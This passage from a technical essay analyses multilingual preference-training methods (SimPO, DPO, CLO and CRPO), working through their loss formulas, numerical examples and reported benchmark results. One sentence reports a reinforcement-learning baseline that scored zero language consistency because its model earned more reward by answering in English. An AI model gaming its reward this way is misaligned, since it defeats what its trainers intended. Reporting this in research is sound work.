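SimPO was adopted quickly. *MDPO* (2025), which adapts it for mathematical reasoning, calls it one of the most popular preference methods. A 2025 table by Lee, Han and colleagues ranks SimPO above DPO, but they copied the scores for DPO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO from the SimPO paper, so the ranking is not independent evidence. Their own method, ε-DPO, beats SimPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval by 3.5 points with Mistral Instruct and 1.7 with Llama 3 Instruct. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder technical questions, it loses by 3.8 points with Mistral and wins by 2.9 with Llama 3.

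All these benchmarks measure chat quality, mostly in English, with both responses in a pair in the same language. A bilingual pair would expose a larger difference between the losses. Suppose a model's average log-probability per token is −2.0 for the chosen Swahili answer and −0.8 for the rejected English one. In SimPO, with β = 2 and γ = 0.5, the argument of σ starts at −2.9, which gives the pair a weight of 0.95, and the weight stays above 0.6 until the Swahili answer is the more probable per token. DPO starts with a margin of zero and a weight of 0.5, and its weight can fall towards zero while the English answer is still more probable per token.

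## How does the same loss compare responses in two languages?

A preference pair can hold two answers that mean the same thing in different languages. The developers of DictaLM 2.0, a Hebrew model, used such pairs because the model sometimes switched languages in the middle of a conversation (*Adapting LLMs to Hebrew*, 2024). They built the pairs from their English and Hebrew fine-tuning data and always marked the answer in the prompt's language as preferred. These pairs made up about 10% of the DPO data.

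*Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026) describes a way to have the model write the answers itself. After the output of a tool call, the developers added an instruction to answer in Hebrew, or one to answer in English. They sampled answers and then deleted the instruction from the stored pair. Both answers therefore have the same prompt, as the derivation of DPO requires.

Bilingual pairs were a small correction added to DictaLM's ordinary preference data. CLO uses only bilingual pairs and starts from base models without instruction tuning.

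### Two pairs from one example

Lee and colleagues start with an English prompt x_en and its answer y_en, and machine-translate both into a target language ℓ to get x_ℓ and y_ℓ. The four texts make two preference pairs.

| Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| x_en (English) | y_en (English) | y_ℓ (translation) |
| x_ℓ (translation) | y_ℓ (translation) | y_en (English) |

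One sentence in the CLO paper's main text lists the translation as both the chosen and the rejected response to the English prompt, but the paper's formulas and appendix have the pairing shown here.

The pair with the translated prompt targets the failure seen earlier in Llama 3, which understood a Swahili question but answered in English. Lee and colleagues assume that the model already has much of the knowledge it needs and can express it in English. Making the English answer less likely and the Swahili one more likely should lead the model to express this knowledge in Swahili. They also assume that a fairly small number of target-language answers in a consistent format is enough to teach the model how to respond.

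The pair with the English prompt trains the model to keep answering English questions in English. Without it, training could push the model towards answering in Swahili whatever the language of the question.

### The margins and the full loss

Each pair has its own DPO margin:

z_en = β [ log( π_θ(y_en|x_en) / π_ref(y_en|x_en) ) − log( π_θ(y_ℓ|x_en) / π_ref(y_ℓ|x_en) ) ]

z_ℓ = β [ log( π_θ(y_ℓ|x_ℓ) / π_ref(y_ℓ|x_ℓ) ) − log( π_θ(y_en|x_ℓ) / π_ref(y_en|x_ℓ) ) ]

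The cross-lingual loss adds the two logistic losses and averages over the examples:

L_CL = − average of [ log σ(z_en) + log σ(z_ℓ) ]

A second component is the negative log-likelihood of the target-language answer:

L_SFT = − average of log π_θ(y_ℓ|x_ℓ)

The full objective mixes the two components with a weight λ:

L_CLO = λ L_SFT + (1 − λ) L_CL

Lee and colleagues set λ to 0.5 and β to 0.1 for every model and language. The NLL term covers only the target-language answers, so the model never directly imitates the English ones.

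Both margins use the same two answers, but each margin uses only one prompt, so β log Z(x_ℓ) cancels in z_ℓ and β log Z(x_en) cancels in z_en.

Adding the two losses also penalises a policy that favours one language everywhere. Suppose training raises z_ℓ to 1.5 by favouring Swahili, and the same change lowers z_en to −1.5 on English prompts. The two losses are then 0.20 and 1.70, for a total of 1.90. An untrained policy has a loss of 0.69 on each pair, or 1.39 in total, so favouring Swahili regardless of the prompt gives a higher total loss than not training.

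CLO updates only the attention layers, which let each position in a text draw on earlier positions. These layers hold about a third of the parameters in Llama 2 7B and about a sixth in Llama 3 8B. Lee and colleagues chose them because earlier interpretability work had located much of a model's knowledge about language in these layers.

### A Swahili prompt worked through

Suppose that, before training, the Swahili answer to a Swahili prompt has a log-probability of −90 and the English answer −40. The English answer's log-probability is 50 nats higher. A nat is one unit of natural logarithm, which corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in probability. Training then changes both log-probabilities.

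| Answer to the Swahili prompt | Reference policy | Trained policy | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili (chosen) | −90 | −80 | +10 |
| English (rejected) | −40 | −45 | −5 |

With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (10 + 5) = 1.5. The DPO loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.20, and the pair's weight in the gradient from 0.5 to 0.18. By these measures, training has made good progress on the pair, but the English answer is still 35 nats more likely than the Swahili one, a factor of about 10¹⁵.

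For the two answers to become equally likely, the margin would have to reach 5. The weight at that point is 0.007, about one seventy-fifth of its initial value, so DPO would almost stop raising the relative likelihood of the Swahili answer before the two were equal.

The NLL term is 80 here, and training can still reduce it, but only by making the Swahili answer more probable, whatever happens to the English one. The term also guards against the likelihood displacement described earlier.

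The NLL term also replaces a separate SFT stage. Lee and colleagues added it because base models have not yet learned to answer questions.

The remaining 35 nats do not determine which language the model will use. The first token or two set the language, while the log-probability of an answer depends on every token. Suppose the reference policy opens with the first token of the Swahili answer 1% of the time and the first token of the English one 90% of the time. If training swaps these two probabilities and changes nothing else, each log-ratio moves by 4.5 and the margin is only 0.9. The model would then start in Swahili 90% of the time, even though the English answer as a whole would still be 41 nats likelier than this particular Swahili answer.

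A modest margin can be enough to make the model answer in Swahili if it comes from the tokens that decide the language. The DPO loss doesn't guarantee this, because it depends only on log-probabilities summed over each whole response. The same margin could come from small changes to 200 later tokens, leaving the model just as likely to begin in English. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) term directly trains the model to produce the first token of the Swahili answer, and continues to raise that token's probability until it is nearly certain.

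### Imitation or preference?

Multiplying the CLO loss by two does not move its minimum and makes it easier to compare with the DPO-plus-NLL loss described earlier. The doubled loss is the DPO loss plus an NLL term whose weight α is 1 for the Swahili prompt and 0 for the English prompt.

Cho and colleagues' objection that the NLL term dominates training therefore applies to CLO. At the start of training, this term pushes up the probability of the Swahili answer 20 times as strongly as DPO does. Taken literally, the formula makes CLO mostly supervised fine-tuning on Swahili answers, with a weak push away from English ones.

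However, the balance depends heavily on whether the code sums or averages the NLL over tokens. The formula sums it, but much training software averages it. For a 200-token answer, averaging would cut the NLL coefficient from 1 to 0.005, a tenth of DPO's 0.05. The preference term would then dominate at the start, and the NLL term would take over later as the margins grew.

In *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2025) tested how well such pairs work in Korean without an NLL term. They built about 10,000 examples, each with a Korean prompt, a chosen answer in Korean and a rejected answer in English. They trained two small instruction-tuned models with DPO, with ORPO, and with SFT on the Korean answers alone. The table shows the results for the larger model, OLMo2 7B. A response passes if more than 90% of its sentences are in Korean, and a sentence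 counts as Korean if at least 90% of its tokens are. Temperature sets how random the sampling is.

| Temperature | Before training | DPO | SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 71.2% | 92.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| 1.0 | 46.0% | 89.4% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 1.2 | 0.5% | 52.1% | 96.8% | 96.8% |

DPO alone moved the model a long way towards Korean, but less far than plain imitation (SFT) did, especially at higher sampling temperatures. At a temperature of 0.7, DPO barely changed the pass rate of the smaller model, SmolLM2 1.7B, which went from 92.6% to 92.3%. Lee, Woo and colleagues conclude that an explicit penalty on the unwanted language suppresses confusion. Their results support a weaker conclusion, because SFT did as well as ORPO without such a penalty. The DPO runs also used settings close to those in the original DPO code, and a higher learning rate might have helped. Still, the results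 fit the worked example, in which the DPO loss falls well before the model has switched language.

### Is CLO different from DPO on the same pairs?

Lee and colleagues argue that CLO differs fundamentally from standard DPO on bilingual data. They say standard DPO handles each language's data independently and teaches the link between prompt language and response language only implicitly, whereas CLO teaches it explicitly by putting both pairs from an example into the same batch.

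The formulas do not support this. Suppose one pools all 12,800 pairs, half with English prompts and half with translated ones, and applies the ordinary DPO loss. The average over the pool is

L_DPO = ½ × average of [ −log σ(z_en) ] + ½ × average of [ −log σ(z_ℓ) ] = ½ L_CL

The cross-lingual loss is therefore twice the DPO loss on the same data. The same parameters minimise both losses, and their gradients point in the same direction. No term combines z_en with z_ℓ, so the two margins affect each other only through the shared parameters, as in ordinary DPO.

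Putting the two pairs in one batch can still make training steadier. A random batch of eight pairs from the pool splits evenly between English and Swahili prompts only 27% of the time. In 29% of batches, at least six of the eight prompts are in one language, and the update will favour answering in that language whatever the prompt's language. CLO's batches are always balanced. But these imbalances average out over many updates, and larger batches reduce them.

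The baseline that Lee and colleagues call SFT+DPO used the same bilingual pairs as CLO. It differed in several other ways.

| | SFT+DPO | CLO |
|---|---|---|
| Model at the start of preference training | After SFT | Base model |
| Imitation of chosen answers | English and target language, in a separate stage | Target language only, in the same loss |
| Parameters updated | All, it appears | Attention layers |
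| Pairs from one example | Drawn independently | In the same batch |

The entry for all parameters is an inference from Lee and colleagues' explanation that CLO uses less memory than DPO because it trains only a subset of them.

The learning rate could also matter. The team trained every model with the same settings, including a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, fifty times the default in the original DPO paper. Lower rates made DPO work in the first popular open models. A rate this high could easily damage a model during a DPO stage with no NLL term, while CLO's NLL term would give some protection. With Mistral 7B in Swahili, the SFT+DPO model won only 35.4% of comparisons against the SFT model it started from, which suggests that something went wrong in the DPO stage.

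The experiments do not separate these explanations. One way to do so would be to train with DPO plus a target-only NLL term on randomly mixed batches, changing nothing else. If CLO still did better, the batching would explain part of its advantage.

### What the labels can teach

CLO always labels the response in the prompt's language as chosen, so a program that recognises languages could assign every label without assessing the answers. For a Swahili prompt, the Swahili translation of an English answer is chosen even if it repeats an error in the original, such as the wrong capital of Kenya, or is garbled where the original is fluent.

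The preference terms therefore train a model to match the language of the prompt. They contain no information about which of two Swahili answers is better. Any improvement in quality has to come from imitating the translated answers, or from knowledge the model already had but could not previously express in Swahili.

The labels also never conflict, so by the argument behind IPO, the KL penalty cannot limit how far the margins grow. Lee and colleagues trained for only one pass through the data, which does limit this growth.

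The rule's direction seems to be right. In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) trained EuroLLM-9B, a European multilingual model, on pairs of its own answers in seven languages. A reward model picked the chosen and rejected answers by quality, so either could be in any of the languages. They then varied the language of the prompt. The table shows the change in average score on a set of mostly knowledge and comprehension tests.

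| Test language | Prompt matches chosen answer | Prompt language random | Prompt matches rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.1 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| German | +1.2 | −0.6 | −1.1 |
| English | +0.3 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Spanish | +0.9 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| French | +0.8 | −2.5 | −4.7 |
| Italian | −1.3 | +3.6 | +7.3 |
| Dutch | 0.0 | −2.6 | −2.8 |

In every language tested except Italian, models did best when the prompt was in the same language as the chosen answer. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott attribute the Italian result to noise from a small number of test sets. The effects in the other six languages are mostly small too, but they are all in the same direction. CLO also matches the prompt's language to that of the chosen answer.

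In CLO, the rejected response is usually a good answer whose only defect is its language. Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *TLPO* that rejecting whole responses can also suppress the valid content in them. A rejected English answer about Kenya may contain the name "Nairobi", a date and a line of computer code, all of which belong in the Swahili answer too. DPO lowers the probability of each of these in its English context, along with the words that are in the wrong language.

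Their alternative, token-level policy optimisation (TLPO), finds the first token at which a response leaves the target language. Among the model's most probable tokens at that point, it rewards those that stay in the language and penalises the others. Choo and colleagues report that this improved language consistency more than DPO and ORPO did while preserving accuracy on other tasks, but they tested it on Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese with models that already wrote those languages well. TLPO needs at least one good candidate among the top tokens, and a base model that is weak in Yoruba may have none.

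### Win rates in six languages

Lee and colleagues trained five base models, one target language at a time, on 6,400 examples in English and their translations. They then asked the models translated AlpacaEval questions, and GPT-4o compared each answer with one from an SFT model trained on the same examples in both languages. A win rate of 50% means no improvement over SFT. The table gives the target-language win rates for SFT+DPO first and CLO second.

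| Model | Chinese | German | Korean | Indonesian | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 59.1 / 70.4 | 51.7 / 54.6 | 62.5 / 77.8 | 54.9 / 56.4 | 65.4 / 83.0 | 52.4 / 64.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.1 / 61.1 | 50.3 / 59.5 | 52.5 / 53.8 | 50.8 / 55.8 | 64.1 / 65.0 | 43.5 / 67.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.3 / 65.2 | 50.5 / 53.7 | 51.6 / 53.9 | 52.4 / 61.7 | 53.9 / 70.9 | 43.5 / 67.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.8 / 57.4 | 49.9 / 50.8 | 48.5 / 50.5 | 50.0 / 51.1 | 35.4 / 51.3 | 50.9 / 51.1 |
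| Qwen 2.5 3B | 54.2 / 59.9 | 53.0 / 54.0 | 52.3 / 62.4 | 53.8 / 54.9 | 51.7 / 74.7 | 45.9 / 68.9 |

CLO beats SFT+DPO in all 30 cases. Its average lead is between 3 and 6 points in Chinese, German, Korean and Indonesian, but 15 points in Swahili and 16 in Yoruba. The standard errors are mostly about 1.7 points, so many of the smaller leads could be due to chance. Mistral hardly benefits from CLO, and outside Chinese its CLO versions are indistinguishable from plain SFT.

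The best-known figure, 83.0% for Llama 3 in Swahili, is doubtful. A table in the appendix of the CLO paper reverses the Chinese and Swahili results, giving 83.0% for Chinese and 70.4% for Swahili. Another experiment in the appendix supports that order. When the models were told to answer in the language of the question, which Lee and colleagues say had little effect, the win rates were 86.1% in Chinese and 70.8% in Swahili. If Swahili's true figure is 70.4%, CLO's lead over SFT+DPO in Swahili shrinks from 17.6 points to 5.0, or to 11.3 if the main table also swapped the baseline's figures. *Language Chain in Alignment* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) later reported that CLO lost to SFT in Swahili with the same model but different data. The large gains for Llama 2 13B and Qwen in the original experiments do not depend on the doubtful figure.

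CLO also improved the English responses. With the models trained for each target language, its English win rate over SFT was above 50% in all 30 cases and higher than SFT+DPO's in 29. This is surprising, since the SFT models were trained to imitate 6,400 English answers and the CLO models were trained to imitate none. The English margin z_en must explain part of this improvement, perhaps along with question-answering habits that the model learns from the Swahili examples and carries over to English.

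The judge had instructions to take account of answers in the wrong language, so CLO could win a comparison by answering in Swahili where the SFT model answered in English, even if its content was no better. Lee and colleagues also tried the original AlpacaEval instructions, which do not mention language, and the win rates barely changed. They barely changed again when the models were told to answer in the language of the question, which should have helped the SFT models if their only fault was answering in English. With Llama 2 13B in Swahili, CLO's win rate even rose, from 70.9% to 74.4%. Either the SFT models ignored the instruction, or CLO's Swahili answers really were better. Counting how often each model answered in the right language would have shown which explanation was correct.

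GPT-4o translated the test questions and judged the answers. It is unclear how reliably it judges Yoruba, and the win rates are not adjusted for response length.

### Tests that do not reward the right language

Two other benchmarks give no credit for answering in the right language. Belebele tests reading comprehension with a passage, a question and four possible answers. The model writes no text, and the option it assigns the highest probability is taken as its answer. MMMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Models write out their answers, but Lee and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it gave the right option, even when the reasoning was in English.

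| Llama 3 8B in Swahili | SFT | SFT+DPO | CLO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate over SFT | (50%) | 65.4% | 83.0% (70.4% in the appendix) |
| Belebele accuracy | 42.0% | not reported | 42.6% |
| MMMLU accuracy | 27.6% | 28.9% | 33.4% |

The first two rows show that judges strongly preferred CLO's answers, whichever win rate is right, but that the model was no better at understanding Swahili passages. CLO seems to have changed mainly how the model responds, as one would expect from labels that depend only on language.

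CLO scored higher than SFT on Belebele in all 30 target-language comparisons, though usually by only one to three points. The two large gains were both in Korean, where Llama 3 rose from 46.7% to 57.7% and Mistral from 29.2% to 48.0%, but Mistral's English score fell from 70.6% to 58.8%. In Yoruba, no CLO model exceeded 32%, and guessing would give 25%, so the high Yoruba win rates come from models that could barely read the language.

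On MMMLU, CLO beat SFT+DPO in the target language in 10 of 12 comparisons; both exceptions were with Mistral. The experiment also included models trained by SFT on target-language data alone, which are the closest available comparison to CLO without its preference terms, although the two methods probably also differ in which layers they train. CLO scored higher than these models in 11 of 12 cases, by an average of 2.3 points. This suggests that the bilingual comparisons or the attention-only training give a modest gain over SFT alone.

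On English MMMLU, Llama 3 scored 49.1% after SFT on English data alone and 44.5% when Swahili data was added. It scored 55.8% with CLO and 56.0% with SFT+DPO. Both methods used the same bilingual pairs, so the pairs themselves probably prevented the drop in English. In the Swahili runs, SFT+DPO did better than CLO in English with three of the four models tested and worse in Swahili with three of the four, which is consistent with the fact that CLO trains the model to imitate only Swahili answers.

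These results come from single runs, and some scores are too low to be informative. With Llama 2 7B in Swahili, for example, SFT scored 17.2% and CLO 24.1%, both below the 25% expected from guessing.

### How much data CLO needs

The team also trained on subsets of 200 to 6,400 examples per language and compared each model with an SFT model trained on all 6,400. With Llama 2 7B, both CLO and SFT improved quickly in Chinese. In Korean, SFT did not improve until it had more than 3,200 examples, and in Swahili it still improved a lot between 3,200 and 6,400. CLO matched the full SFT model in Swahili with 1,600 examples and outperformed it with 3,200.

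CLO needed less data with Llama 3 8B, where 400 examples in the target language were enough to match SFT on all 6,400. SFT reached its final level with 1,600 examples in Chinese and Korean, but needed all 6,400 in Swahili.

This may be the most useful finding for a small team, although going from 1,600 to 6,400 examples costs little when a 1.2-billion-parameter model translates them. The saving matters more if people have to write or correct the Swahili answers.

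### What the ablations changed

Lee and colleagues tested the target-only NLL term by adding one for the English answers, so that the model learned to imitate those too. With Llama 3 trained for Swahili, the Swahili win rate fell from 83.0% to 74.5%, while the English one rose from 65.4% to 67.8%. (In the main results, the English win rate before this change is 61.4%, not 65.4%.) The 8.5-point loss in Swahili looks large next to the 2.4-point gain in English, though a team that cares more about English could reasonably add the term. Changing λ might have a similar effect, but the team kept it at 0.5 for consistent comparisons.

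The other ablation compared attention-only training with training every parameter, using Llama 2. GPT-4o compared the two versions of CLO directly.

| Target language | Attention-only version wins, target language | Attention-only version wins, English |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| Korean | 52.7% | 52.7% |
| Swahili | 29.7% | 50.1% |

Updating a fraction of the parameters worked as well as updating all of them in Chinese and Korean, but much worse in Swahili, where the fully trained version won 69.6% of the comparisons. A likely reason is that Llama 2 could already write some Chinese and Korean, so training mostly had to change when it used them. Its Swahili was so limited that it had to learn the language itself, which requires changes elsewhere in the network.

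The main results all use attention-only training, so CLO's Swahili and Yoruba scores might have been higher with full training, at least for Llama 2. Full training would also remove much of CLO's efficiency advantage. In the team's setup, attention-only CLO needed up to 55% more GPU memory than SFT but about 30% less than DPO, and it took about as long as SFT or slightly longer.

The translations are the least tested part of the method. Lee and colleagues inspected some by hand and found few major errors, but they did not measure how translation quality affects the outcome. They argue that the comparison with SFT is fair because both methods train on the same translations. That holds for the ranking of the methods, but translation errors can still lower the quality of the Swahili that a CLO model writes, since the NLL term trains it to reproduce them.

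## Can one loss teach both the right language and the better answer?

CLO's labels depend only on language, so they cannot teach a model which of two Swahili answers is better. Rewarding only correct answers does not teach the model to answer in the right language. A reinforcement learning baseline in *Think Natively* (2025) that used this kind of reward had the best accuracy of the methods compared but a language consistency of 0.0, because the model earned more reward by answering in English.

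Lee, Kim and colleagues introduced Cross-lingual Ranking Preference Optimization (CRPO) in August 2026 to teach a model both the right language and the better answer with one loss. Two of the paper's four authors also worked on CLO.

### Four answers to one prompt

CRPO starts with an ordinary English preference pair and translates the prompt and both responses. For the translated prompt x, it ranks all four responses:

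target chosen > English chosen > target rejected > English rejected

For a Swahili question, the good Swahili answer comes first, then the good English one, the poor Swahili one and the poor English one. Each response has the score

s_i = β log( π_θ(y_i|x) / π_ref(y_i|x) )

which is DPO's implicit reward. The ranking loss adds up a term for every pair in which response i ranks above response j:

L_rank = average of Σ Δ_ij log( 1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)) )

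The four responses make six pairs, and each term is the DPO loss for one pair multiplied by a weight, Δ_ij, because log(1 + e⁻ᶻ) equals −log σ(z). All four scores use the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels in every difference. The English answers came from an English prompt, but the loss uses their probabilities given the translated prompt, so the derivation still holds.

The formula, LambdaLoss, comes from research on search engines, where the task is to rank documents for a query. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) had already applied it to implicit rewards, with the prompt as the query and the responses as the documents. With two responses and no weights, the formula reduces to DPO.

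### What the weights do

The standard weight, called LambdaRank, is

Δ_ij = |G_i − G_j| × | 1/D(τ_i) − 1/D(τ_j) |, where D(τ) = log₂(1 + τ)

G is the gain, a fixed value for each kind of response. In CRPO the gains are 9, 7, 5 and 4, in the order of the ranking. τ is the response's current position in the list when sorted by the model's own scores, so the weights change during training.

The LambdaRank weight for a pair of responses measures how much swapping them would damage the ranking. Search engineers grade a ranking by its discounted cumulative gain, the sum of G/D(τ), in which the top positions count most. The four responses total 17.64 in the intended order. Swapping the first two lowers the total to 16.90, so the weight for that pair is the difference, 0.74.

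For the main experiments, Lee, Kim and colleagues used a variant called nDCG2, which replaces the second factor with one that depends only on d, the number of positions between the two responses:

Δ_ij = |G_i − G_j| × | 1/D(d) − 1/D(d + 1) |

The table gives both weights when the model already ranks the four responses as intended.

| Preferred response | Other response | What differs | Gain difference | LambdaRank | nDCG2 |
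|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target chosen | English chosen | Language | 2 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Target chosen | Target rejected | Quality | 4 | 2.00 | 0.52 |
| Target chosen | English rejected | Both | 5 | 2.85 | 0.35 |
| English chosen | Target rejected | Both, in conflict | 2 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| English chosen | English rejected | Quality | 3 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Target rejected | English rejected | Language | 1 | 0.07 | 0.37 |

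The team chose the gains so that quality would count for more than language. The gains of the two target-language responses differ by 4, while those of the two good responses differ by 2. LambdaRank's weights give quality more weight, as intended, but nDCG2's don't. In nDCG2, the distance factor shrinks faster than the gain difference grows, so the language comparison at the top gets more weight (0.74) than the quality comparison in the target language (0.52).

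Liu and colleagues took their labels from a reward model, so LambdaLoss gave larger weights to a list scored 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 than to one scored 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. They considered this an advantage. CRPO also discards this, because it gives every list the same four gains, however close the original English pair was.

The full loss adds an NLL term for the good target-language answer:

L_CRPO = (1 − α) L_NLL + α L_rank

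With α at 0.2, the imitation (NLL) term has four times the weight of the ranking term, and the small β of 0.1 weakens the ranking term further. Early in training, with the nDCG2 weights above, the NLL term pushes up the good answer's log-probability about 50 times as strongly as the ranking term does. As with CLO, this assumes that the code sums the NLL over tokens. If it averages over a 200-token answer instead, the ranking term is about four times as strong as the NLL term.

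### Should a good English answer beat a poor one in the user's language?

The middle of the ranking is questionable because it places a good English answer above a mediocre Swahili one. Someone who reads only Swahili can get something from the mediocre Swahili answer but nothing from the English one, however good it is. Lee, Kim and colleagues defend the order on practical grounds. In a pilot study, models learned to switch language more easily than to tell good answers from bad, and the language signal could outweigh the quality signal. Ranking the good English answer third would strengthen the language signal again.

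They tested this on Llama 3 8B with two other sets of gains. One set, 7, 3, 1 and 0, keeps the same order but widens the lead of the good target-language answer. The other swaps the order of the middle two responses. For each set of gains, the table adds up the six comparisons to give the net push on each response's log-probability under nDCG2, assuming the four scores are nearly equal and in the intended order, and leaving out the NLL term. The last two columns are measured win rates against an SFT model.

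| Gains (target chosen, English chosen, target rejected, English rejected) | Target chosen | English chosen | Target rejected | English rejected | Korean | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 7, 5, 4 (used in CRPO) | +1.61 | +0.39 | −0.89 | −1.11 | 68.8% | 62.2% |
| 7, 3, 1, 0 | +2.75 | −0.35 | −1.15 | −1.25 | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| 9, 5, 7, 4 (middle swapped) | +1.61 | −0.89 | +0.39 | −1.11 | 66.2% | 67.1% |

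CRPO's gains make the good English answer to a Swahili question more likely, while the two alternative sets of gains make it less likely. Both alternatives had win rates four or five points higher in Swahili. CRPO's gains led by one to three points in Chinese, Korean, Indonesian and Bengali, but those leads are weak evidence for the chosen order because the benchmark has only 805 questions, which gives each win rate a standard error of about 1.7 points.

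Both of the better settings for Swahili have a wider gap than CRPO between the good Swahili answer and the good English one. The order probably doesn't explain the result, since one of these settings has the same order as CRPO. Lee, Kim and colleagues also suggest that a stronger push towards the language helps when the model's grasp of it is weak. A team working on Swahili or Yoruba should treat the gains as a setting to tune.

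The choice among weighting formulas mattered less. LambdaRank, nDCG2 and a mixture of the two all beat ordinary DPO. Giving all six pairs the same weight was clearly worse, which the team attributes to models drifting back to English. The arithmetic is consistent with this explanation, since equal weights give the good English answer a third of the upward push that the good target-language answer gets, compared with a quarter under nDCG2 and about 2% under LambdaRank. But equal weights could also change the strength of the ranking loss relative to the NLL term, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

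The team also tried an older ranking loss, PRO, on the same four responses. The resulting models mostly answered in the right language, but the judge preferred them to plain SFT only 25% of the time in Chinese and 11% in Swahili with Llama 3, and 7% in Swahili with Mistral. Scores this low seem more likely to come from damaged models than from a coarser training signal, so they are weak evidence about which ranking loss is best.

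### Win rates in five languages

Lee, Kim and colleagues took 3,000 UltraFeedback items, had gpt-5-chat translate them, and kept a tenth for testing. They trained three base models with each of three methods: SFT+DPO, CLO and CRPO. gpt-5-chat also compared the trained models' answers to translated AlpacaEval questions with those of an SFT model. It was told to penalise answers in the wrong language. The table gives the win rates for the three methods in the order above.

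| Model | Chinese | Indonesian | Korean | Swahili | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58.5 / 56.1 / 64.3 | 58.9 / 53.9 / 64.5 | 55.4 / 50.2 / 64.0 | 38.1 / 44.0 / 43.7 | 35.7 / 30.9 / 36.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.4 / 58.1 / 62.4 | 60.4 / 53.0 / 68.4 | 66.0 / 53.4 / 68.8 | 47.0 / 44.9 / 62.2 | 36.9 / 33.3 / 55.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.1 / 55.0 / 63.1 | 58.5 / 52.0 / 68.2 | 52.9 / 48.3 / 63.7 | 27.3 / 35.4 / 52.0 | 24.6 / 18.0 / 48.6 |

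CRPO has the highest win rate in 14 of the 15 cases, and adjusting for answer length hardly changes its scores. With Llama 3, it leads SFT+DPO by only two or three points in Chinese and Korean, and that lead would have been at most half a point with either of the alternative sets of gains. The lead is 15 points in Swahili and 19 in Bengali.

Those leads are large partly because the baselines did badly. In Swahili and Bengali, SFT+DPO and CLO lost to plain SFT with every model. CRPO also lost to plain SFT in three of the six combinations of model and language, so stopping after SFT was the safest choice for Llama 2 in both languages.

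A separate reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored the methods' answers to the held-out prompts. With Llama 3, CRPO and SFT+DPO scored almost the same in Korean (0.91 and 0.87), but CRPO scored much higher in Swahili (1.12 against −0.21). These scores support the judge's results without relying on gpt-5-chat, which might favour models trained on its own translations.

CRPO's gains over SFT+DPO on knowledge and reading tests were mostly small. The largest was on Belebele, a reading comprehension test, where Llama 3 scored 68.7% in Korean with CRPO and 57.6% with SFT+DPO. On AlpacaEval in English, every CRPO model still beat its SFT counterpart, but SFT+DPO did better than CRPO for Mistral models adapted to Chinese or Korean.

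### Why CLO lost its lead

In the CRPO experiments, CLO scored below SFT+DPO in 13 of the 15 cases, whereas in its own paper it scored higher in all 30. SFT+DPO refers to a different baseline in each paper. Lee, Hong and colleagues ran their DPO stage on CLO's bilingual pairs, which differ only in language. The baseline in the CRPO experiments used pairs with a better and a worse answer, both in the language of the prompt.

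| | CLO paper | CRPO paper |
|---|---|---|
| What the SFT+DPO pairs contrast | Language | Quality |
| Source data | 6,400 OpenAssistant answers | 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs |
| Translator | M2M100 | gpt-5-chat |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Passes through the data | 1 | 2 |
| Judge | GPT-4o | gpt-5-chat |
| Llama 3 in Korean, SFT+DPO | 62.5% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3 in Korean, CLO | 77.8% | 53.4% |

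The later baseline is a better use of DPO because it learns which answers are good. CLO's pairs cannot encode that information, even when the dataset supplies it. This difference explains how SFT+DPO could overtake CLO, but not why CLO's own win rate fell by 24 points, since each paper measures CLO against an SFT model.

One likely reason is that the second SFT model was harder to beat on language. It learned from gpt-5-chat's translations, which are probably much cleaner than those of a 1.2-billion-parameter translator. If SFT alone makes a model answer in Korean, as it did in Lee, Woo and colleagues' experiments, a method that teaches only the choice of language has little left to improve.

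Lee, Kim and colleagues may also have trained CLO with unsuitable settings. They tuned the learning rate, but the highest value they tried was 10⁻⁵, a fifth of the one in the CLO paper. They don't mention restricting training to the attention layers, a restriction used in the CLO paper. Some of their CLO models look damaged. On Belebele, CLO with Llama 3 scored 35.1% in Indonesian and 28.7% in Swahili, where guessing gives 25%. The same combinations scored 58.7% and 42.6% in the original paper, even though only the later test included a worked example.

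So the retest is good evidence that CLO's large gains depend on the set-up, and weaker evidence that CLO is worse than DPO on quality pairs. It doesn't show that comparisons between languages are useless, because CRPO includes them and did much better in Swahili than the baseline without them. The experiments don't include a version of DPO trained on one quality pair and one language pair per prompt, which would show whether the four-way ranking is needed. The ranking also takes more computation, because the model must process four responses at each step.

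### Margins and probabilities on held-out pairs

The team also measured how training changed the implicit reward margin between chosen and rejected responses on the 300 held-out items, using Llama 3. CRPO widened the margin the most, followed by SFT+DPO. CLO's margins were almost the same as the SFT model's, and slightly worse in Indonesian, as one would expect because CLO's labels never compare two answers in the same language.

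CRPO also raised the log-probability of the chosen responses in every language tested, so its margins did not come from likelihood displacement, the fall in the chosen response's probability that DPO often causes. The other two methods left these log-probabilities close to the SFT model's. The NLL term alone probably doesn't explain CRPO's rise, because SFT+DPO appears to have had one with the same weight.

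Lee, Kim and colleagues write that SFT+DPO left the rewards of chosen responses roughly unchanged, raised those of rejected responses and still widened the margin. These claims cannot all be true on average, because the margin is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected response's reward.

### Letting the result choose the language

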